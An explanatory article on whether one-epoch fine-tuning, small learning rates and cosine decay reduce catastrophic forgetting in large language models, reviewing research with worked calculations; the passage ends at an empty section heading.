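# Limiting fine-tuning to a single epoch on narrow data, and whether this and other simple settings reduce forgetting

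## Fine-tuning, epochs, learning rates and how forgetting is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its developer first trains it on an enormous, mixed body of text (pretraining), then trains it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. The result is an aligned, general-purpose model. Fine-tuning here means training this finished model further on a much smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job.

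The model then often gets worse at other jobs. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, traces the name for this, catastrophic forgetting, to McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990), who found that early neural networks lost much of their skill at one task after learning a second. The simplest remedies leave the data and the training method alone and change only a few settings: making one pass through the data, changing the model by small amounts, and shrinking those amounts along a cosine curve as training goes on. Judging them requires calculating what the settings do and being careful about what counts as forgetting.

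### What supervised fine-tuning does

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the training set consists of prompts with example answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers token by token. Call the prompt $x$, the tokens of the example answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, $\theta$. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, define the loss, the number that training pushes down, as a sum over the tokens of the answer:

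$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The examples to which the model gives the lowest probability therefore change its weights the most.

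SFT counts as off-policy training because the model always continues the example's words rather than its own, whereas on-policy training uses answers that the model itself has produced. More important for forgetting, the loss covers only the fine-tuning answers. If those answers are about chemistry, a change to the weights that improves the model's chemistry but ruins its code still lowers the loss.

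Fine-tuning on narrow data is common despite that risk because a few thousand examples can greatly improve a general model where it is weak. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, describe the usual case, in which users find an ability that needs improving and fine-tune on data for that ability. They generally cannot mix the new examples into the original training data because they do not have it. The fine-tuning set therefore covers one task or domain and is often very small. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,674 multiple-choice chemistry questions and, in a separate run, on 1,501 bar-exam questions with written explanations. They chose settings with forgetting in mind, and accuracy rose from 34% to 69% on the chemistry test and from 50% to 73% on the bar-exam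 test.

### Steps, epochs and the learning rate

Training lowers the loss through many small changes to the weights. For each change, the software takes a handful of examples (a batch) and computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which the loss on that batch would rise and how steeply. Then it moves the weights the opposite way. Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, write this basic rule, up to a change of letters, as

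$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t)$$

Each such change is called a step. The number of examples used to compute it is the batch size, and the multiplier $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. With 6,000 examples and a batch size of 16, one epoch takes 6,000 / 16 = 375 steps. Two epochs take 750 steps, while a single epoch at batch size 64 takes 94.

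Learning rates for fine-tuning are small numbers: Joshi and colleagues tried seven on their 7-billion-weight model, from 5e-6 (0.000005) to 1e-4 (0.0001). The rate need not stay fixed during a run, and the rule by which it changes is the schedule. A common schedule begins with warmup, a straight-line rise from zero to the peak learning rate. Cosine decay then brings the rate down along half a cosine wave:

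$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t - t_w}{T - t_w}\right)\right)$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak, $\eta_{\min}$ the floor, $t_w$ the step at which warmup ends and $T$ the last step. With a floor of zero, the rate still stands at 85% of its peak a quarter of the way down. It reaches 50% halfway and 15% at the three-quarter mark. Loshchilov and Hutter devised the curve for image classifiers and reset the rate to its peak several times in a run, whereas language-model training normally uses a single descent. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) puts the usual warmup in pretraining at 0.1% to 0.5% of the steps. Fine-tuning runs are far shorter, and warmup can take a larger share of them: 10% in the main experiments of Joshi and colleagues.

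Adding up the learning rates of all the steps gives a crude figure for how much training a run contains. A constant rate of 1e-5 over 375 steps sums to 3.75e-3. Cosine decay to zero halves that, to about 1.9e-3, because the curve lies above half the peak for as long as it lies below it, and by equal amounts. Adding a warmup makes no difference to the sum, since a straight line from zero to the peak also averages half the peak. Here is the same arithmetic for a few other ways of training on those 6,000 examples:

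| Epochs | Batch size | Schedule | Peak learning rate | Steps | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | constant | 1e-5 | 375 | 3.75e-3 |
| 1 | 16 | cosine to zero | 1e-5 | 375 | 1.9e-3 |
| 2 | 16 | cosine to zero | 1e-5 | 750 | 3.75e-3 |
| 1 | 16 | cosine to zero | 2e-5 | 375 | 3.75e-3 |
| 1 | 16 | cosine to zero | 5e-5 | 375 | 9.4e-3 |
| 1 | 64 | constant | 1e-5 | 94 | 9.4e-4 |

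The sum has some standing in the research literature. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, found that the area under the learning-rate curve, together with a second term for the decay, predicts a language model's loss at any point in a training run. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, carried the idea over to models that first learn from general text and then switch to text from one domain. Such a model's loss on general text ends up higher than if it had never switched, and they fitted the difference as

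$$\Delta L = B\left(1 - (1 + E \cdot S)^{-\beta}\right)$$

where $S$ is the sum of learning rates since the switch and $B$, $E$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The damage comes fast at first and then levels off. These were models of 106 million to 1.7 billion weights reading large bodies of text, though, which is some way from a few thousand example answers.

### How far the weights move

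The sum would track the movement of the weights more closely if every step had the size of the learning rate and they all pointed the same way. Neither is true. Most fine-tuning of language models uses an optimiser called Adam, or its variant AdamW, in place of the plain rule above. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, replaced the gradient with a ratio of two running averages, so that each weight changes by

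$$\Delta_t = -\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}$$

where $\hat m_t$ averages the recent gradients for that weight and $\hat v_t$ averages their squares (a tiny constant in the denominator is left out here). The overall scale of the gradient cancels. If recent gradients agree, the ratio is close to 1 in size and the weight moves by about the learning rate. If they disagree, the ratio is close to 0 and the weight hardly moves.

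So the learning rate is roughly the most one weight can change in one step, and 3.75e-3 is roughly the most it can change over the whole run in the example. But if a weight's gradient was zero at every earlier step, its first nonzero update can reach about 3.2 times the learning rate with Kingma and Ba's default settings.

A weight's net movement can be far smaller than the ceiling. A weight that took 375 full-sized steps up or down at random would typically end about 1.9e-4 from where it started, a twentieth of the sum. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) makes the same distinction between path length and net displacement for diffusion models. Late in those training runs, a constant learning rate left the most net movement, and explicit decay reduced it the most.

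Many training setups store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. When a very small update is added to a comparatively large weight, the result rounds back to the old value. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) calculates that an update of 1e-5 cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004. In the action module of SmolVLA, a robot-control model, 88% of the weights are above that size.

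Keeping a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, where small updates can accumulate, fixes this, but *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) describes setups without such a copy as common. Without one, halving the learning rate also halves the size above which weights stop moving. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a lower rate in such a setup both shrinks the updates and causes rounding to suppress more of them. A small learning rate, or the tail of a cosine schedule, may therefore seem gentle partly because some weights don't move at all.

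Even the true distance a model's weights move would not be enough to determine how much it forgets. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* that, for small changes, the damage depends on both the distance and how sharply the original loss curves in the direction the weights move. Joshi and colleagues measured the weights' drift from their starting point in three ways and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. The sum of learning rates is useful for comparing how much training two recipes contain, but finding out what a model has forgotten requires testing it.

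### Forgetting as a drop in test scores

Forgetting is the drop in general abilities that fine-tuning causes, where general abilities are whatever the model could do before and should still do afterwards, refusing harmful requests included. The most direct way to measure it is to give the model the same tests before and after. Joshi and colleagues define two differences in accuracy:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{tuned}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{original})$$

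$$\text{forgetting} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{original}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{tuned})$$

"New" is the target task, the one that the fine-tuning is meant to teach, and "prior" is an average over tests of older abilities. Retention is the other side of forgetting: how much of those abilities the model keeps. Five tests come up again and again in this literature:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, a test of general knowledge.
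- IFEval: requests containing instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics problems in words, which take several steps to solve.
- HumanEval: short programming problems, which a model passes if its code runs correctly.
- TruthfulQA: questions to which many people would give a false but popular answer.

Scores on these tests are safest to compare within a study, because studies can score the same test differently. On TruthfulQA, Joshi and colleagues use MC1, which gives credit when the model ranks the one correct option first. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses MC2, the total share of probability the model gives to the true options. The two studies also differ on IFEval, where one uses lenient matching and the other strict.

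Luo and colleagues report forgetting as a percentage of the starting score, while most other work uses percentage points. In their study, BLOOMZ-7.1b fell from 33.08% to 25.61% on MMLU after training on five tasks in a row, a loss of 7.5 percentage points, or 23% of the starting score. Even the larger figure understates the loss, because MMLU questions have four options and random guessing earns 25%. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) corrects for guessing. It assumes that a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and picks evenly among $k$ options on the rest. If the overall score is $a$, the share answered without guessing is $(ka - 1)/(k - 1)$. For BLOOMZ-7.1b, that share falls from 10.8% to 0.8%.

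An average over tests can mislead in the opposite direction, or hide where the damage is. In the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, the average prior score fell by 9.9 points after the bar-exam training. MMLU hardly moved (71.8% to 71.6%), so testing on MMLU alone would have missed the forgetting. Competition mathematics fell from 72% to 53% and IFEval from 73% to 50%.

A lower score also does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for code that, when asked who was president of the United States, may answer and then continue into program code, leaving the answer buried in the output. These models score lower because they have become worse at answering in the expected form. The distinction may hardly matter to a user, but it matters to anyone who hopes to recover the ability with a better prompt.

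### Forgetting as distance from the original model

Kalajdzievski proposed a different yardstick. Take some general text, let the original model predict each next token, and then measure how well the tuned model predicts those predictions. In the notation used for SFT, averaged over a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x_{<t})$$

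where $\hat y_t$ is the token that the original model predicts at position $t$. This is the ordinary next-token loss (the cross-entropy) with the original model's predictions in place of the real text. It does not start at zero, since the original model is not certain of its own predictions either, so what counts is the rise.

The case for it is that a model's answers can change a lot while its accuracy barely moves. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat, an aligned model from Meta, for 200 steps on 6,400 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model was tested on the challenging section of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the tuned model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions. Accuracy hardly reflected these changes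 because most of them either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

The remaining 32.8% can include questions on which the model switched from one wrong option to another, so Kalajdzievski goes too far in reading all of it as questions on which the tuned model succeeds or fails differently. Questions that went from right to wrong must exceed those that went from wrong to right by 2.1 percentage points, and the two groups together cannot exceed 32.8%. Between 2.1% and about 17.5% of the questions therefore went from right to wrong. Luck accounts for part of that range, since by the correction that Harmon and colleagues use, guessing alone would turn about 7% of the questions from right to wrong on a four-option test with these two scores.

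Harmon and colleagues propose measuring forgetting question by question. They count only answers that were right before training and wrong after it, subtract the number expected from guessing, and report wrong-to-right changes separately. They argue that knowing one president does not make up for forgetting another. This seems the most informative score-based measure and requires only a record of the individual answers, but most experiments on training settings report only averages.

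Agreement with the original model has its own weakness, because any change counts against the tuned model, even the correction of an old mistake. Agreement is better treated as an early and sensitive sign of change than as a measure of harm.

The rise in ordinary loss on general text, with the real next token as the target, is a measure of forgetting that falls between the two approaches. Watts and colleagues use it, as do Wang and colleagues. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) breaks the total rise into the contributions of single steps, so the effect of the learning rate at each step can be examined.

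### The three claims

The recipe of one epoch, a small learning rate and cosine decay rests on three claims that could be true or false independently:

1. Training for one epoch instead of several reduces forgetting at an acceptable cost.
2. A small peak learning rate reduces forgetting at an acceptable cost.
3. Cosine decay, compared with a constant learning rate, reduces forgetting at an acceptable cost.

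A claim that a setting reduces forgetting is trivial unless it also accounts for how much the setting reduces the gain on the target task. Joshi and colleagues observe that a model trained with a learning rate of zero forgets nothing but also learns nothing. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) recommends the smallest fine-tuning rate that does not hurt performance on the target task. The advice to stop after one epoch includes no such condition. Stopping there also does not guarantee that a model won't forget, since Kalajdzievski trained for a single epoch throughout and still found that forgetting grew with the number of steps.

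The claims are also hard to test separately, because each of the three settings lowers the sum of learning rates over all steps. Going from two epochs to one halves this sum, as does halving the peak rate or replacing a constant rate with cosine decay to zero. If a model forgets less after one epoch than after two, the reason may only be that it was trained less, and a lower learning rate could have had the same effect. A fair test of cosine decay compares it with a constant rate at half the peak, such as a cosine curve that starts at 2e-5 against a constant 1e-5.

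## How training on narrow data damages other abilities

An ordinary language model processes every token with the same weights, so a training step that makes a chemistry answer more likely also changes how the model handles a programming question or a harmful request. During pretraining, later batches would include code and conversation that counteract any damage, but a narrow fine-tuning set contains no data that could do this.

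*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered general capability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Such losses can hurt even someone who cares only about the target task. For example, a user may ask for the solution to a maths problem in lowercase letters only. A model that has become better at maths but worse at following instructions fails that request if it solves the problem but uses capital letters.

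Fine-tuning on a narrow target task can damage other abilities because they share weights with that task. The amount and timing of the damage depend on which weights training changes first and how much the old abilities rely on them.

### A model with two weights

Take a model with just two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0, and a target task with the loss

$$L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + 0.05\,(b-1)^2$$

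Both weights should end up at 1, but the loss is ten times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$. Suppose training follows gradient flow, the idealised limit in which the steps are infinitely small and time $t$ stands for the sum of the learning rates. Each weight then moves at a speed equal to the downward slope of the loss, which gives

$$a = 1 - e^{-t}, \qquad b = 1 - e^{-0.1t}$$

At $t = 2$, $a$ has reached 0.86 and $b$ only 0.18. The loss has fallen from 0.55 to 0.043, which is 92% of the possible reduction. About four fifths of the remaining loss comes from $b$, which takes until about $t = 20$ to reach 0.86.

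Now give the model an old ability that uses the same two weights and has a loss of zero at the start. The damage is the rise in that loss. Here it is for an old ability that depends mostly on $b$ and for one that depends mostly on $a$:

| Loss on the old ability | Damage at $t = 2$ | Damage at $t = 20$ | Share already done at $t = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05a^2 + 5b^2$ | 0.20 | 3.79 | 5% |
| $5a^2 + 0.05b^2$ | 3.74 | 5.04 | 74% |

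If the old ability depends on $b$, stopping at $t = 2$ gives nearly all of the gain with a twentieth of the damage. If it depends on $a$, $t = 2$ is too late. Limiting the damage to 0.20 would require stopping at about $t = 0.22$, with only 33% of the gain.

So early stopping helps only when the model learns the damaging directions late in training. The target loss is the same in both cases, so nobody can use it to tell them apart. Advice to stop after one epoch assumes that real fine-tuning resembles the first row of the table.

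### Moving less and moving in smaller steps

In gradient flow, the result depends only on $t$. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves $t$ unchanged and, as long as the steps are small, ends in nearly the same place. Twenty ordinary steps at a rate of 0.1 take $a$ to 0.878, forty steps at 0.05 take it to 0.871, and the limit is 0.865. Lowering the learning rate in a run of fixed length therefore has approximately the same effect as stopping early. Gradient flow leaves out the size of the steps, the noise from small batches, and the way the loss curves between steps, so any further benefit has to come from these.

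Step size can affect forgetting even in a model with two weights. A single step at a rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 0.1, for a target loss of 0.0405. Tiny steps reach the same loss at about $t = 2.09$, with $a$ at 0.88 and $b$ at 0.19. The large step moves further in the steep direction, $a$, and less far in the shallow one, $b$. If the old ability depends on $a$, the large step does more damage (5.00, against 3.84 for tiny steps), but if it depends on $b$, the large step does less (0.10 against 0.22). Small steps therefore don't always do less damage, and experiments are needed to see how step size affects forgetting in real models.

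For *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion weights each on Anthropic-HH, a collection of assistant dialogues, at a range of constant learning rates. When they compared runs at the same training loss, those with higher rates scored lower on six multiple-choice tests of general ability. A looser fit to the training data therefore cannot be the only reason the low-rate runs forgot less. However, the comparison uses loss on the training examples, and Rofin and colleagues say they cannot advise on how to balance forgetting against performance on new examples of the target task.

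To explain the result, they measured how far the model's internal activations had rotated away from those of the original model. Along individual steps early in training, the rotation grew in proportion to the length of the step, but each further increase in length lowered the loss by less. Longer steps therefore cause more rotation for the same reduction in loss.

This explanation is incomplete, because it compares single steps from the same starting point. With one weight, every run that reaches a given loss without overshooting ends at the same value, whatever its step size. Whole runs can differ only if there are many ways to fit the data. The same work includes a toy model where this is true, a small network with 100 coordinates and fewer examples than coordinates, so many solutions fit the examples perfectly. Training it with small steps kept most of the pretrained features, while training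 it with large steps lost many of the features irrelevant to the new task.

### Early damage and intact knowledge

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can lose an old ability early in fine-tuning. To control everything the model knew, they invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people and then taught it to answer questions about them. Finally, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. They set fine-tuning to 62,500 steps, with a learning rate that started at only 5e-6. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the final stage.

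To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from the whole run, trained each for one epoch on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not include the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost them should have failed. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and the checkpoint from the end of training recovered to 96%. The model still contained the facts but had stopped giving them in its answers.

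The paper describes this as a loss of "task alignment", meaning the link between a task and the knowledge it needs, not alignment in the safety sense. Its measurements of the weights fit this idea. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same subspace as the original question-answering training had, which suggests that those steps were undoing it. Later steps changed the weights in quite different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input.

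This is the bad case from the two-weight example. The learning rates of 150 steps at 5e-6 add up to at most 7.5e-4, less than half the 1.9e-3 of the earlier one-epoch example with cosine decay from 1e-5. The models and data are too different to apply the number directly, but damage this fast would be complete well before the end of a first epoch. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Tülu 3, a broad set of instructions, general scores similarly dropped at the beginning and then stayed roughly level while the training loss continued to fall.

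The recovery test is evidence that forgetting does not destroy the old knowledge, at least for the invented people. This contradicts a common description of forgetting, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that the updates for a new task physically overwrite the weights that encode the old one, so that the knowledge is destroyed and only retraining can bring it back. The guide supports this claim with the ordinary update rule and the statement that the loss on the old task rises. But the loss could rise whether the knowledge was destroyed or remained intact.

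That test made it easier for old knowledge to survive, though, because the new people shared no facts with the old ones. The model never had to learn anything that contradicted what it had already learned. Fine-tuning on data that conflicts with old knowledge might well overwrite that knowledge.

Evidence from ordinary models also mostly suggests that fine-tuning blocks access to abilities rather than erasing them. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B chat for ten epochs on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals then restored the share to about 99%, although ten examples are far too few to teach the behaviour from scratch. Harmon and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work. In one, by Kotha and colleagues (2024), fine-tuning skews the model's implicit inference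 about which task it is facing but leaves its abilities in place. In the other, by Jiang and colleagues (2024), the decline comes mainly from a lost ability to follow instructions.

Joshi and colleagues found that most of the drop in their experiments came from tests in which the model has to write its answer (following instructions, programming, mathematics and handling harmful requests). Scores fell much less on tests that only require the model to rank given options. One would expect this if the model kept its knowledge but lost the ability to express it. However, this is weaker evidence than the recovery test, because a written answer is many tokens long and even slight general damage could cause an error at many points.

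Zheng and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss. After plain fine-tuning, their model answered 11% of the old questions correctly. Mixing 20% of the old data into the new training raised that to 77%. The best result without old data was 44%, from freezing the bottom layers and stopping once the model had learned the new task. Freezing the bottom three layers also raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 47% to 53% in a sequence of eight instruction tasks, but it lowered the success rate from 62% to 54% in a test of learning edited facts.

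### Why some models forget more than others

The two old abilities in the two-weight example differ only in where their loss curves steeply. This is the dependence on curvature that Watts and colleagues describe, and they put it into a formula. After long pretraining the slope of the original loss is close to zero, so the leading term in the damage from a small change $\Delta$ to the weights is the quadratic one:

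$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

Here $\|\Delta\|$ is the distance moved and $\kappa$ is the curvature, often called sharpness, of the old loss along the direction of $\Delta$. When the old ability depends on $b$, the squared distance grows 2.2-fold between $t = 2$ and $t = 20$, while the curvature grows 8.4-fold. Together they account for the 19-fold growth in damage, and direction contributes much more than distance. This may be one reason Joshi and colleagues could not tell catastrophic runs from harmless ones by how far the weights had moved.

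Watts and colleagues tested the formula on models with 60 million weights, fine-tuned on code. It usually overestimated the damage. The estimate was close at small fine-tuning rates but grew looser as the rate increased, so the formula works better as a rough upper bound than as a prediction.

Sharpness differs between models, and longer pretraining seems to increase it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with published intermediate versions, on Anthropic-HH. For each checkpoint, they used the learning rate that worked best on the target task. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions. Springer and colleagues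 call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in the larger OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

They then trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the models trained on more text got worse by more. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and higher rates made the reversal come sooner. A rate below the best one for the target task could delay the reversal, but the model then learned the task less well.

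Their theory shows how this can happen in a simple linear network, which learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma^{\text{pre}}$ lowers the pretraining loss by about $(\sigma^{\text{pre}})^2$. If the new task requires strength $\sigma^{\text{ft}}$, fine-tuning shifts the feature to that strength and raises the pretraining loss by about $(\sigma^{\text{ft}} - \sigma^{\text{pre}})^2$. A feature that pretraining has not yet learned stays at zero and adds no damage. Each feature learned in pretraining is therefore another that fine-tuning can damage. If the new task requires more than twice the feature's pretrained strength, the pretraining loss ends up higher than if the feature had never been learned.

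Rofin and colleagues attribute the damage less to the amount of text than to the learning rate used in pretraining, which usually falls towards the end. Gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. The weight $a$ in the example has a curvature of 1, so at any learning rate above 2 each step would overshoot by more than the last. They argue that a high pretraining rate therefore keeps the model out of regions of very high curvature, and that lowering the rate lets the model enter them. It is unproven whether this applies fully to language models, since their training uses noisy batches and Adam-like optimisers.

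SmolLM3-3B offers a natural test of learning-rate decay because its learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and then dropped. Its estimated sharpness was flat until the drop and then rose steeply, and forgetting after 500 steps of fine-tuning jumped at the same point. But when Rofin and colleagues tested the effect directly, they could not reproduce it. They continued pretraining from a SmolLM3 checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once with a constant rate and once with decay over the second half, and sharpness changed similarly in both runs. They suspect that the runs were too short or that the change of training data interfered, and they do not claim to have established causation.

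Springer and colleagues' small models all finished pretraining at a learning rate of zero, but those pretrained on more text were still more fragile, so the final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation. Learning-rate decay may still contribute, because a longer cosine schedule also spends more steps at low rates.

Watts and colleagues provide better causal evidence because they changed the pretraining recipe and then measured forgetting. In models with 60 million weights, lowering the learning rate only over the last 5% of pretraining gave the best trade-off between learning code and forgetting, although lowering it over the last 20% gave a better model before fine-tuning. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards flatter regions of the loss by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is worse. At the same fine-tuning loss on code,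 this reduced the rise in the pretraining loss from about 0.5 to 0.1.

The effect was smaller at a more realistic scale. Applying the method to OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens at the end of its training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, and by 35% after fine-tuning on Tülu 3. It did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on MusicPile, a set of texts about music, and Watts and colleagues leave the reason open. These results concern decay during pretraining, so they are not an argument against decay during fine-tuning. Someone who downloads a finished model gets it with its sharpness already set, and can control only how, and how far, the weights move during fine-tuning.

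### Interference inside the model

Curvature describes how sensitive a model is without explaining why a change for one task should affect another at all. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, trace it to the way models store features. A model appears to represent far more features than its internal activations have dimensions, which it can do only by giving them overlapping directions. If feature $i$ has direction $f_i$ and strength $s_i$, reading it off the activation $h = \sum_j s_j f_j$ gives

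$$f_i^\top h = s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j\,(f_i^\top f_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It does little harm in varied text, because any two features are rarely active together and training keeps their directions almost perpendicular.

Fine-tuning on narrow data can merge features that other tasks need kept separate. Suppose that two features occur together in every fine-tuning example. Merging them into one shared direction does not hurt performance on those examples, and it frees room for other features. But when general text later activates only the first feature, the merged direction represents it as half of the first and half of the second. If the false signal from the second feature makes a wrong token score higher than the right one, the model makes an error on a task that was not in the fine-tuning data.

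This account has more theory than evidence behind it. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and counted the cases on general tests in which a wrong token overtook the correct one. Training on grade-school mathematics produced 2.3 million new cases, and adding a loss term designed to prevent them reduced the number to 1.5 million. The loss term raised general accuracy only from 66.8% to 68.3%. Both runs also included general data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of narrow fine-tuning, and the counts do not show whether features had merged.

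The published counts also don't add up. The original model had 18.6 million crossings. Adding the 2.3 million new ones and subtracting the 5.7 million that training repaired should leave about 15 million, but the reported total is 4.4 million. At least one figure is wrong, unless the two models were counted on different sets of tokens.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines circuits, groups of components that together carry out a computation. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning on science questions disrupted more of the original circuits than reinforcement learning did and led to more forgetting. The model also learned the new task faster with supervised fine-tuning, which may partly explain the extra disruption.

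These accounts largely overlap. Merged features or broken circuits could be how high curvature shows up inside the model, and either could block access to knowledge the model still has. They don't establish whether the damage comes early or late in training, and the benefit of stopping after one epoch depends on that timing.

A simpler explanation, that the model runs out of room and must drop old abilities to fit new ones, does not by itself account for how much forgetting depends on the training settings. Joshi and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, which has twice as many weights as their main model. This larger model still forgot catastrophically under some settings, while others gave similar gains with little or no forgetting.

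## One pass over the data or several

The advice to stop after one pass began as a way to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse on new examples of the same task. Forgetting makes a model worse at other tasks, so preventing overfitting may do little to reduce it. An extra pass both repeats examples and adds training steps, so their effects are hard to separate.

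### Where the one-epoch rule comes from

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. The validation loss, measured on held-out examples of the same kind, got worse after one epoch. OpenAI still trained for 16 epochs, and the extra passes raised the scores from a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. People also preferred the results.

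Repetition caused more trouble for the reward model. It learned from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and because each prompt had four to nine answers, a single answer could appear in as many as eight pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt together in one update solved the problem. Reward models are still sometimes limited to one epoch. *HelpSteer3* (2025) trained its reward model for one epoch, or 94 steps, to avoid overfitting, but the best checkpoint on validation data came at step 80, before the epoch ended.

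The habit also draws on a much-discussed observation in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (Howard and Whitaker, 2023). They fine-tuned a language model for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions and saw the training loss fall in steps, from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch and to below 0.2 at the end of the second. The loss hardly changed within the second and third epochs. They attributed this pattern to the model's ability to recognise a question after seeing it once.

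A second run supported this. The learning rate rose and fell once in each of two epochs, and the questions came in the same order both times. In the second epoch, the loss fell sharply on questions the model had first been trained on at a high learning rate, then rose again on those it had first been trained on at a low one. How much the model memorises from a single exposure therefore depends on the learning rate at that moment.

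Validation loss got worse once the model became very confident, but in the three-epoch run its accuracy on held-out questions kept improving. This can happen because confident mistakes raise the loss so much. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, giving the right option a probability of 0.6 on those and 0.3 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.79. After more training it answers 70% correctly, giving the right option a probability of 0.95 on those and 0.01 on the rest, and its average loss rises to 1.42.

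Even for preventing overfitting, whether to stop after one epoch depends on the circumstances. Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?* logs Llama 2 7B training for three epochs on 5,000 coding examples. At the higher of two learning rates, validation loss rose almost as soon as the examples began to repeat. At the lower rate, it did not worsen much until the third epoch. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that its models could repeat their data 64 times before overfitting, and *EvoLM* (2025) describes about three epochs as the common choice for fine-tuning.

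These experiments all concern the target task. Howard and Whitaker suspected that such fast learning would make forgetting worse, but they did not measure it.

### Does repetition itself cause forgetting?

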